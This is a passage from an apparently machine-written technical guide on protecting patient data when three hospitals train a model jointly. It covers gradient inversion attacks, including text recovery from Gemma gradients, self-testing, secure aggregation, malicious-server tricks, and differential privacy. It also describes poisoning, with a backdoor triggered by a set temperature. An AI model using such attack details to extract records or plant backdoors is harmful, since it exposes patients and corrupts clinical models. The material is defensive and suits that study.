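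The researchers attacked Gemma-3-4B-IT with 16-token passages and added varying amounts of random noise to the gradients. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which count shared tokens regardless of order.

| Passages per batch | DAGER, no noise | TIGER, no noise | DAGER, noise 0.00001 | TIGER, noise 0.00001 | TIGER, noise 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 0 | 97.4 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 98.9 | 0 | 89.8 | 38.1 |
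| 4 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 0 | 92.9 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 0 | 83.9 | 19.4 |

The lowest scores may be weak evidence that an attack recovered any text. In a separate test on an encoder, a model that reads the whole text at once, an older attack scored about 23 on batches of 16 with or without noise, so it may have been guessing common words. Kalikman and colleagues also found that the model's accuracy held up until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level at which they tested attacks. A project could therefore add more noise than was tested against TIGER and lose little accuracy. The tests added noise without the clipping and accounting that differential privacy requires, so the results do not show that a given privacy budget fails.

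### The dispute over realistic training

Most early experiments gave the attacker the exact gradient of one small batch. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became substantially weaker without them.

Zhu, Huang and Xie then tested nine attacks in simulated federated training, with 10 or 100 clients and batches of 10 or 50 images. They started with conditions that favoured the attacker and moved on to harder ones only if an attack showed promise. With 100 clients holding about 500 small images each, the best attack that followed the normal protocol produced a few vaguely recognisable pictures. With 10 clients holding about ten times as many images each, it produced only blocks of colour. The most successful server-side attack reproduced some images closely and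 failed on others, but it required the server to insert two extra layers in front of the model, which any client could notice and which made training worse. The researchers concluded that none of the attacks could effectively breach client data in realistic settings, even without defences.

Du and colleagues came to a similar conclusion after testing the leading attacks on a range of models, batch sizes and training stages. They call gradient inversion "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They also point out that a reconstruction can resemble the original but lack its important information. In one test, the attacks recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed.

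Fan and colleagues disagree with Du and colleagues. Both groups presented their papers at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. Fan and colleagues argue that the gradient contained the information all along, and that earlier attacks failed because their search methods never converged on it. Their attack, FedLeak, matches only the largest half of the gradient's entries, which carry most of the information, and takes smaller steps when it is about to overshoot. They tested it on microscope images of lung and colon tissue divided among 100 clients with 200 images each. The clients started from a pretrained model and made one pass over their images in batches of 16, or about 12 steps. Three volunteers compared the reconstructions with the originals and found a strong match in content for 20.4% of them, versus 0.35% for the best competing attack.

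The two groups also have different standards for success. Both use LPIPS, a neural-network measure of how different two images look, with 0 meaning identical. Du and colleagues treat a reconstruction scoring above 0.1 as unrecognisable. FedLeak's average of 0.34 would count as complete failure by that standard, yet people could match one image in five. The comparison is rough because the images differed in size and type, but it suggests that Du and colleagues' threshold misses some real leaks.

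*Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) improved the recovery of single images with an attack that first matches the direction of the gradient to get a coarse picture, then matches the size of its entries to fill in the details. For one small photograph and an untrained model, the paper's decibel scores correspond to a typical error per pixel of about 0.4% of the full brightness range, compared with 5% for the best earlier attack. For one tissue image, the error was about 9% instead of 19%, and the boundaries of lesions were clearly visible in the recovered image.

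With batches of 16 or more, however, the new attack was no better than the best earlier ones, and its pictures became blurred. Zhu, Yang and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest when clients, such as phones, do little computation per round, and that attackers may struggle against large systems with heavier local training.

### What decides whether an attack works

**Batch size.** A larger batch gives an attacker more unknown values to recover. Du and colleagues found that attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. They also proved that if a batch contains more values than the model has weights, at least one other batch produces the same gradient, so an attacker can't be sure which was the original. But Fan and colleagues point out that most models have far too many weights for this proof to apply. A small image network has about 4.9 million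 weights, 48 times the number of pixels in a batch of 128 handwritten digits. A batch of 50 patient records with 100 fields each has only 5,000 values, so the hospitals can't rely on this proof either.

**Local steps.** After one local training step, a client's update is the gradient multiplied by the step size. After several steps, it is a sum of gradients computed at slightly different weights, and the server receives only the total. The next table compares two experiments. Du and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same four small photographs, while Fan and colleagues used a new batch of 16 tissue images at each step. In both columns, higher numbers mean worse reconstructions.

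| Local steps | LPIPS, Du and colleagues | Typical pixel error, Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 17% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 19% |
| 12 | not tested | 21% |

Both groups found that more steps make reconstruction harder. They disagree about when reconstruction stops being useful to an attacker, and neither found a point where the leak suddenly disappears.

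How much a model update leaks depends on the model's training stage and architecture. Untrained models usually leak more because their gradients respond more strongly to each input. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, the attack produced useless images after about 15 of 100 rounds, and they concluded that attacks work only early in training. Fan and colleagues attacked as late as round 10,000 and found that the results changed little after the first several rounds. Zhu, Yang and colleagues still recovered facial details from a fully trained model, though they attacked one image at a time. Joining training late is therefore a weak defence. Du and colleagues also found that skip connections, which carry a layer's input directly to a later layer, make a model easier to attack. In Fan and colleagues' tests, deeper and wider versions of the same network leaked more.

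**What the attacker knows.** Du and colleagues rank assumptions about what an attacker knows or can do from 0 to 5. At level 0, the server knows only the model, the gradient, and the number and size of the records. Level 1 adds general patterns, such as the smoothness of images. Level 2 adds the statistical distribution of the client's data, level 3 the training settings, and level 4 the averages and variances that some networks compute for each batch. At level 5, the attacker can alter the model. Du and colleagues regard levels 2 to 4 as strong assumptions because clients do not have to reveal this information. But in the hospital project, the developer wrote the training script, so it knows the training settings (level 3) from the start. If it has worked with other hospitals, it may also know the statistical distribution of the data (level 2).

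The server also sees many updates from the same client. Zhu, Yang and colleagues deliberately limited their attacker to a single round, but *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage that accumulates over several rounds as one of the ways attacks have expanded.

Training small adapters instead of the full model reduces what the server receives, which Du and colleagues say severely limits an attacker. The gradient for the first adapter matrix is still made of inputs multiplied by errors, but a rank-8 adapter has only 8 columns, so the gradient reveals at most 8 mixtures of the inputs in each layer. This is much less than a full gradient reveals about a batch of hundreds of tokens, though it could still be enough to recover a very short text.

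These results suggest that whole hospital records would be hard to reconstruct for a server that only observes the updates, though counts of diagnoses are probably easier to obtain. Hospital A is the most exposed because it has the fewest records and takes the fewest steps. The protection also depends on settings that the developer controls. If a later version of the training script makes each hospital send a single gradient over all its records, an attack like VGIA becomes possible. The hospitals should therefore fix the batch size and a minimum number of steps in the code they approve, and check both before every job.

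### Testing a project's own configuration

A team can learn more by attacking its own system than by comparing it with published experiments. The team should run the real training script and record exactly what the server receives, including any compression or rounding. Each hospital can run the test on its own premises, or the team can use public or synthetic records with the same fields.

The test should begin with one record, one step and an untrained model, conditions under which the attack ought to succeed. If it fails, the team's code probably has a mistake. The team can then change one factor at a time until it reaches the real configuration, as Fan and colleagues did. They identified eight factors that influence the result: batch size, model, dataset, training stage, starting weights, the attacker's extra information, local steps and defences. For Hospital A, the sequence might go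 from one record to a batch of 50, then from one step to 20, then from the starting weights to models saved early, midway and late in training.

The simulated attacker should have all the information a real one could have. In this project, that means the learning rate, the batch size, the record counts, several rounds of updates, and similar medical data if the developer has any. The team should try more than one family of attacks, and separately test an attacker who is allowed to alter the model. This separate test should also show whether the hospitals' checks detect the altered model.

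Average scores can hide serious leaks. If an attack recovers 1% of Hospital A's 1,000 records exactly and returns nonsense for the rest, the average looks reassuring, but ten patients have lost their privacy. The team should count the records that the attack recovers and look closely at unusual patients, whose data may stand out. It should also check whether an attacker could tell the correct reconstructions from the wrong ones. For tabular data, the team should compare the attack's accuracy with that of guessing. If 90% of patients are non-smokers, an attacker who always answers "non-smoker" gets 90% of that field right without looking at any update.

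Group properties and membership need separate tests. In the group-property test, the attacker estimates how many patients have each diagnosis, and the team compares the estimates with the true counts. In the membership test, the hospital trains the model many times, with a chosen patient's record in half of the runs, and the attacker guesses from each update whether the record was included. Being right about half the time is no better than chance, but being right 80% of the time means the updates reveal membership, even though nobody has reconstructed a record.

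A successful attack shows that the configuration leaks, but a failure shows only that the attacks tried, with this much effort, did not work. *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) broke several defences that had looked very effective by training a model on other data to turn gradients back into inputs. A team that tested slightly noisy gradients with DAGER in May 2026 would have recovered nothing, but TIGER, published in June, recovered 97% of the tokens from single passages under the same noise.

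A good attack can fail because of how the team testing it sets it up. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, FedLeak reconstructed batches of 16 tissue images with a typical pixel error of about 12%. Zhu, Yang and colleagues used a different network with different starting weights, and their error was about 23%, even though they ran FedLeak on one tissue image at a time, which should have been easier. A team that had tried only this second setup would have thought FedLeak harmless.

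Updates also remain useful to an attacker after training ends. A server that keeps Hospital A's updates can attack them again whenever someone publishes a better method, and the hospital cannot take them back. So the hospitals should fix any leak the tests find, but a clean result is not a reason to omit secure aggregation, which hides individual updates, or differential privacy, which limits what any attack can reveal.

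## Adding secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation lets the developer's server add up the hospitals' updates without seeing any individual update. The exact sum still contains information about patients, so a project may also need differential privacy.

### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known protocol, which was designed at Google for training on phones. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its contribution and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out in the total.

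In the earlier example of a single weight, the hospitals' weighted contributions were +0.02, −0.03 and +0.03. The protocol works with whole numbers, so the hospitals multiply by 1,000 and get 20, −30 and 30. They also calculate modulo 1,000, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1,000. Hospitals A and B agree on the mask 417, A and C on 85, and B and C on 640.

| Hospital | Contribution | Masks | Sends |
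|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | + 417 + 85 | 522 |
| B | −30 | − 417 + 640 | 193 |
| C | 30 | − 85 − 640 | 305 (−695 + 1,000) |

The server adds 522, 193 and 305 to get 1,020. The remainder is 20, so the combined update is +0.02, as before. The server learns nothing about Hospital A's contribution from the 522, because every possible contribution fits some pair of masks and all pairs are equally likely.

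The modulus has to be large enough to hold the sum. A modulus of 1,000 can represent results from −500 to 499. If each hospital's values take 16 bits, the sum of three values takes 18 bits, so the messages grow by only an eighth.

The hospitals can hide their record counts in the same way. Each multiplies its update by its count, masks the result, and sends the count as one more masked number. The server divides the sum of the weighted updates by the sum of the counts, and learns only the total number of records, 10,000, rather than each hospital's count.

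Each pair of hospitals agrees on a short seed, and both expand it into the same long list of masks with a pseudorandom generator, because exchanging a separate random mask for every weight would be slow. To agree on the seed, they use Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Each hospital shares a public key and keeps a secret one, and combining A's secret key with B's public key gives the same seed as combining B's secret key with A's public key. The server can pass the public keys along without being able to work out the seed.

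### When a client drops out

Suppose Hospital C's connection fails after A and B have sent their numbers. The server's total is 522 + 193 = 715, which still includes the masks 85 and 640 that C's number would have cancelled. The server has to subtract both masks to get −10, the sum of A's and B's contributions.

Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with secret sharing. Before sending anything, each client splits its secret key into shares and distributes them among the clients. Any t shares can rebuild the key, while fewer reveal nothing. If C disappears, the server collects shares of C's key from the others and uses them to compute the missing masks.

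But C may just be slow. If its 305 arrives after the server has recovered the masks, the server can calculate 305 + 85 + 640 = 1,030 and learn that C's contribution was 30. A dishonest server could do this deliberately by claiming that C had dropped out. So each client also adds a personal mask and distributes shares of the mask's seed. The other clients reveal shares of a client's key (if it dropped out) or of its seed (if it finished), but never both. In the version that protects against malicious servers, the clients also sign the list of survivors, so the server can't give them different lists.

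If c of the n clients collude with the server, the protocol is secure as long as 2t > n + c. With three hospitals and t = 2, one hospital can drop out, but the protocol isn't secure if any hospital colludes. With t = 3, the protocol withstands one colluding hospital, but a single dropout stops the round. The hospitals should choose t = 3 and wait for whoever is missing. *FederBoost* (2020) simplifies the protocol considerably by assuming that the participants are large organisations that don't drop out.

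Phones often drop out, and recovering their masks is slow. In Bonawitz and colleagues' tests with 500 clients and 100,000 values each, the server needed 2 seconds when every client finished, 62 seconds when 10% dropped out and 143 seconds when 30% did. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies mask recovery as a major bottleneck for large groups.

### One message per client

Pairwise masks also make clients wait for one another, because they need each other's keys before they can send anything. If ten phones check in every second, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and the first ones may have left by then. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024; presented at CRYPTO 2025) describes a design that avoids this wait.

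In Willow, each client encrypts its update with its own fresh key. It then encrypts that key so that only a committee of other parties can decrypt it, and sends both ciphertexts in a single message. Adding up the encrypted updates gives the sum of the updates, encrypted with the sum of the keys. The real encryption is more complicated, but addition modulo 1,000 shows the idea. If the three keys are 300, 450 and 900, the hospitals send 320, 420 and 930, which add up to 670. The committee decrypts only the total of the keys, 650, and the server subtracts it to get 20.

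A majority of the committee must be honest. The tests assumed a committee of 100 members. Their work does not grow with the size of the update. For updates of 100,000 values, each client uploaded less than 500 KB and required about 0.4 seconds of server time. If the server may be malicious, verifiers must also check that it counts each client only once.

Newer protocols are meant to simplify this further. *TACITA* (Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues, 2025) eliminates the setup for each aggregation, and *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) is designed for a lighter committee. Three hospitals with reliable servers have little need for any of this.

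### How a server can still isolate one hospital

With only three clients, B and C can still work together to learn A's value. They subtract their own values, −30 and 30, from the sum of 20, which leaves A's 20. No protocol that reveals the exact sum can prevent this.

The server can achieve something similar by running a round twice. Suppose it collects the sum from all three hospitals, claims the round failed, and repeats it without C. The sums are 20 and −10, and the difference, 30, is C's contribution. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes this attack for data analysis in general. The hospitals should therefore refuse to repeat a round with fewer members.

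**Fake clients.** A malicious server could invent Hospitals B and C, agree on masks with Hospital A in their names, and contribute zeros for them, so that the sum is just A's update. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues require a public key infrastructure, a trusted way for clients to check which public key belongs to whom. This is difficult to set up for phones because they have no prior connection to each other. Eichner and colleagues call such attacks a major continuing challenge for secure aggregation, and Willow doesn't prevent them.

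The hospitals can solve this more easily because their IT departments can call each other and compare keys. They shouldn't let the developer issue the certificates, since it could create NVIDIA FLARE startup kits for hospitals that don't exist.

**Different models for different clients.** The server could send Hospital A the real model but give B and C a copy with extremely negative biases in the first layer. In a model with ReLU, B's and C's records would then add nothing to that layer's gradients. The first-layer part of the sum, which reveals records most directly, would come from A alone, so the masks would not protect A even if they worked correctly. To rule this out, the hospitals can each compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of the model they receive and compare hashes before they train. They also have to inspect the model, because the server could send the same malicious one to everybody.

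### Poisoned updates

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training data or the updates. It may make the model worse overall, or it may plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. For example, an attacker inside Hospital C could relabel sick patients as healthy and set their recorded temperature to exactly 37.77 °C. The finished model might do well on every ordinary test and still miss the disease in any patient with that temperature.

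An attacker can also exaggerate an update to outweigh everyone else's. If C contributes 410 instead of 30, the combined update becomes 400 instead of 20. The developer would question an unmasked 410 next to 20 and −30, but with masks it sees only three random-looking numbers and their sum.

Secure aggregation stops the developer from studying a hospital's patients, but also from finding a saboteur. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that it lets an attacker submit any values, and that the server may not have suitable data for testing the resulting model. Bonawitz and colleagues expected to notice an obviously broken sum and repeat the round with other clients, but they warned that a client could double its real values without attracting attention.

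A zero-knowledge proof offers a partial compromise by letting a client prove that its hidden numbers lie within an agreed range without revealing them. In 2017, such proofs would have required more computing resources than the entire protocol. Bell-Clark and colleagues believe that more recent input checks would work with Willow. A range check would stop the 410, but an attacker could still plant a backdoor through many small updates that all pass. The hospitals can at least test each new model on their own held-out patient data before accepting it, which should catch crude sabotage.

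### What differential privacy promises

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but someone might still learn about a patient from the sum or from the finished model. Differential privacy addresses this by adding randomness to training. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one individual, and for every set S of possible results,

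Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one patient can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Together, ε and δ make up the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. δ should be far below one divided by the number of patients, because a procedure that published each patient's record with probability δ would satisfy the definition of differential privacy.

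Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient was in the training data. Ignoring the tiny δ, the attacker can guess correctly at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. This is 73% for ε = 1, 88% for ε = 2 and 99.7% for ε = 5.76. These limits hold even if the attacker knows every other patient's record, so real attackers usually do worse. Reconstructing a whole record is much harder than guessing whether it was in the data, which is called membership inference. McKenna and colleagues say that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, but note that earlier work found even larger values effective against reconstruction.

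The definition doesn't cover facts about groups. If the model learns that smokers are more likely to have the disease, people can draw conclusions about any smoker, whether or not that person took part.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy. It changes each training step as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for every record in the batch.
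2. Clip each gradient, which means shortening it if its length exceeds a limit C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random Gaussian noise to every number in the total. The noise has standard deviation σ · C, and σ is called the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

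Clipping is necessary because one unusual patient's gradient could otherwise be arbitrarily large, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that DP-SGD imposes this limit on gradient size artificially instead of deriving a tight one from the training procedure.

Each step uses up some of the budget, and accounting means keeping track of the total. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) makes this easy because its budget, ρ, adds up from step to step. If a patient's gradient enters every step, each step costs 1/(2σ²). With σ = 7.07, a step costs 0.01, so 50 steps cost ρ = 0.5. A standard formula converts this into the more familiar ε:

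ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives ε = 0.5 + 2√(0.5 × 13.8) ≈ 5.76. Converting each step separately would give about 0.75 per step, or nearly 38 in total, so adding up the ρ values before converting gives a much tighter bound. More precise methods give slightly lower values than the formula. For a Google keyboard model with ρ = 0.0144 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, Daly and colleagues report ε = 0.994, while the formula gives 1.17.

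Training on random batches reduces privacy loss, because a patient who is rarely in a batch rarely affects a step. The privacy calculation normally assumes Poisson sampling, in which every record has the same independent chance of entering each batch. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) observe in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that most practical systems instead shuffle the records and work through them in order, but report the privacy budget as if they had used Poisson sampling. Shuffling has weaker provable guarantees, so the reported ε may be too low. The hospitals should check that their privacy accounting assumes the sampling method they use.

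Ertan and van Dijk also prove that too little noise gives poor privacy. For one pass over shuffled data in M steps, σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M) to avoid this. Hospital A takes 20 steps per pass, so it needs a σ of at least 0.41. With a lower σ, some attacker who sees every noisy step could correctly tell, at least 71% of the time, whether a given record was included. The minimum falls very slowly as the number of steps grows and is still 0.19 for a million steps.

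### A record, a patient or a hospital

An ε means little without its privacy unit, the thing whose presence it hides. If the unit is a record, a patient with three records gets weaker protection than the stated ε. In zCDP, the budget for k records is k² times the budget for one, so a ρ of 0.5 per record becomes 4.5 for this patient, and ε rises from 5.76 to about 20.3. The hospitals should group each patient's records before clipping and agree on how to handle patients who have been to more than one hospital.

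The unit can be less intuitive for text. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with 1 billion weights, guarantees ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Each copy counts as a separate unit, so the guarantee is weaker for a person whose details appear in many places.

A project can also protect whole clients. This often suits phones, since a phone usually belongs to one person. For the hospitals, it would require the model to come out almost the same with or without Hospital C, which has 60% of the data, so the model could learn hardly anything from C.

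### Who adds the noise

If the server adds the noise, it can add exactly as much as the total needs, but everyone has to trust it to add the noise and not to inspect the updates first. If each client adds enough noise to protect itself, nobody has to trust the server, but the total contains far more noise than necessary. In a distributed protocol, each client adds a small share of the noise and secure aggregation hides the individual updates, so the server sees only a sum that already contains enough noise.

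The following table compares these options for a model with a million weights, ρ = 0.5 and 50 steps, assuming everyone takes part in every step. The last column gives the typical length of the noise in the average gradient. After clipping, the true average gradient has a length of at most 1.

| Whom the noise protects | Who adds it | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 patients at Hospital A, which trains alone | Hospital A | 7.1 |
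| One of 10,000 patients at three hospitals | Each hospital, enough for its own patients | 1.2 |
| One of 10,000 patients at three hospitals | The server, or the hospitals in shares | 0.71 |
| One of three hospitals | The server, or the hospitals in shares | 2,400 |
| One of a million phones | Each phone, enough for itself | 7.1 |
| One of a million phones | The server, or the phones in shares | 0.0071 |

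Training can succeed even when the noise is as long as the gradient, because the noise points in a new direction each time and partly cancels out. Over 50 steps this improves the ratio about sevenfold at best, which is nowhere near enough to protect a whole hospital. With a million phones, the noise is negligible from the start. This is the main reason why three hospitals are a hard case for differential privacy and a million phones an easier one. (A real system would use a sample of the phones in each round. That means more noise in each average, but the sampling can save some of the privacy budget.)

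The simplest option is for each hospital to run DP-SGD on its own patients. This adds about 1.7 times as much noise as generating the noise jointly, but Hospital A's protection then doesn't depend on the server, B or C. If the hospitals share the noise and B and C reveal their parts, only a third of the variance remains to protect A's patients, so their ρ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and their ε from 5.76 to 10.6. Sharing the noise would also require the hospitals to combine their gradients after every step, so they would lose the protection they get from taking many local steps.

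Sharing the noise among participants works better for phones in principle, but Google ran into practical problems with it. Daly and colleagues report that in one such system, used for selecting text on Android phones, the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee because the system could not choose phones at random as the theory requires. Google could only test that model's privacy by experiment. Its keyboard models have formal guarantees, but these hold only if the server adds the noise honestly.

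An honest server also has to count how many times it runs a computation. Eichner and colleagues warn that anyone who can repeat a computation with fresh noise can average out the noise. A hundred repetitions reduce it to a tenth. The privacy budget therefore has to include failed runs and any trial runs whose results people see.

### What the noise costs in language models

McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights, at 18 different noise levels, to find the best use of a given amount of computing. The best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. For training with 10²² arithmetic operations, it had about 100 million weights instead of 10 billion. It also needed far more text for its size. For ε between 1 and 10, training worked well with 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per weight, whereas a common rule for ordinary training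 is 20.

Most of the extra computing goes into large batches. The noise in a step doesn't depend on how many records are in the batch, so a larger batch dilutes it. The gains eventually level off. With 100 million people's data and ε = 1, going beyond about 10²⁰ operations brought little improvement. More computing then helps only if the project also gets more people's data or accepts a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model optimally would take data from a billion people, even with a generous ε of about 10.

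Google trained VaultGemma, for example, on 2,048 chips for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per weight. The table compares it with the 2019 model GPT-2 and with Gemma 3 1B, a similar model that Google trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
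| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's own summary is that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

Fine-tuning an existing model with differential privacy takes much less computation, but it protects only the data used for fine-tuning. *DP-OPD* (2026) trained small private language models with the help of larger ones on a single graphics card in two to four days. Adapters also help, because noise affects only the weights being trained. With 65,536 trainable weights instead of a million, the 0.71 in the table of noise lengths falls to 0.18.

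Results on medical text can look encouraging. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), GPT-2 fine-tuned on clinical notes had a perplexity of 26.6 at ε = 6.37 and 33.1 at ε = 0.22. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Both were well below the original model's perplexity, so the model learned a good deal about clinical notes even at ε = 0.22, a very strict privacy budget.

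But a model can predict text well and still get facts wrong. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then had it write articles on subjects from the training set and measured the percentage of its claims that the corresponding Wikipedia article supported.

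| Subject | Before fine-tuning | No differential privacy | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and models | 32.9 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| Science | 52.1 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 53.5 |

At ε = 8, the model did not improve on AI articles, where most of the facts were new to it, and made only about a third of the usual improvement on science articles. The differences are small, and on AI articles the difference between ε = 16 and no privacy was not statistically significant, but human raters also found more errors in the private model's articles. On science articles, the private model often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one but still made more false claims. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge summaries should therefore check the summaries' facts rather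 than rely on perplexity.

Training on human preferences may suffer even more. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) argues that this training learns from the difference between two gradients, one for the preferred answer and one for the rejected answer, and that noise can easily swamp this difference early in training. It offers an unproven conjecture that the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε², so halving ε would require four times as many.

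### Pruning and other ad hoc defences

Adding noise lowers a model's accuracy, so researchers have looked for less damaging ways to make updates harder to invert. Pruning sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero, gradient dropout removes entries at random, and Soteria masks parts of the last layer's gradient. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* compares these methods on chest X-rays and proposes a new one, NODE, which adds noise only at right angles to the gradient. The next table shows how similar the reconstructed images are to the originals, where 1 means identical, under a basic optimisation attack and under CI-Net, a stronger generative attack.

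| Defence | Model accuracy | Basic attack | CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Pruning | 86.1% | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Soteria | 89.0% | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Gradient dropout | 86.2% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Noise, scale 0.001 | 85.2% | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Noise, scale 0.004 | 85.0% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| NODE, strongest setting | 89.3% | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Soteria works very well against the basic attack but does nothing against CI-Net, so a team that tried only the basic attack would overestimate it. Pruning does better against CI-Net, but the attack still reached 0.85 on small photographs. The rows for noise give no ε, so they don't show how well a particular privacy budget protects images.

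NODE has the best results in the table, and the paper argues that it has the same privacy budget as DP-SGD if no single record's gradient is too large compared with the average. But NODE's noise is at an exact right angle to the true gradient, which gives an attacker a simple test. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 4) and NODE adds (−8, 6), so the client sends (−5, 10). An attacker who suspects that a certain record was used computes its gradient, subtracts it from what the client sent, and checks whether the difference is at right angles to that gradient. If the attacker guesses (3, 4), the difference is (−8, 6), and 3 × (−8) + 4 × 6 = 0, which confirms the guess. A wrong guess such as (4, 3) gives 4 × (−9) + 3 × 7 = −15. Ordinary Gaussian noise can point in any direction, so it doesn't allow this test. NODE may make pictures hard to reconstruct, but it can't provide differential privacy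 with a useful δ.

The hospitals can still prune their updates to save bandwidth. If they prune after clipping and adding noise, the differential privacy guarantee still holds, because further processing cannot weaken it unless that processing uses the records again.

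## Setting up a confidential training machine

The hospitals can encrypt all 10,000 records and send them to a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a rented cloud machine, instead of exchanging masked or noisy updates. The developer encrypts its starting weights and sends them there too. If the project also needs differential privacy, the machine can add the noise once for all the hospitals. Setting this up involves choosing the hardware, building the program that will run on it, and making sure that only that program receives the decryption keys.

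### The confidential virtual machine

Cloud companies mostly rent out virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine. The software that runs them, the hypervisor, can normally read their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are processor features that prevent this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) explains that each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key. A circuit in the processor's memory controller uses the key to encrypt data written to memory and decrypt data read back, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. AMD's older SEV also encrypts memory, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP because it also protects the memory against tampering.

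Intel's TDX places the entire virtual machine inside the trust boundary, including its operating system and every service running on it, while Intel's SGX encloses only a single program, which leaves less code to trust. But Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX considerably easier to use with complex software. They also warn that TDX users have to encrypt the virtual disk themselves, whereas the SGX software in their study protects stored files automatically.

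Memory encryption also doesn't protect against someone who can log in to the machine. Many clouds manage their programs with Kubernetes, and *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) warns that a Kubernetes administrator can use a single command to open a command line with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. The system described in the paper releases keys only to the approved program, not to the whole virtual machine, and disables the functions that would let an administrator dump the program's memory. The hospitals could go further and leave remote login out of the machine.

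### Connecting the GPUs

Most training runs on GPUs, which have their own memory and exchange data with the main processor over a connection called PCIe. Anyone who can tap that connection could read the data, so a GPU in confidential mode uses a bounce buffer:

1. When the virtual machine starts, its driver and the GPU agree on a secret key by Diffie–Hellman key agreement.
2. The virtual machine encrypts a batch of records with this key and puts it in the bounce buffer, a piece of memory that the host can read.
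3. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered or replayed it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

Results go back the same way. Training a large model takes several GPUs, which also exchange gradients and intermediate results directly over faster links called NVLink. NVIDIA's Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and its successor Blackwell (B200) differ mainly in how they protect these links.

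| | Hopper, one GPU | Hopper, eight GPUs | Blackwell B200, up to eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between GPUs | None | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Closed to the host | Closed to the host | Closed to the host |

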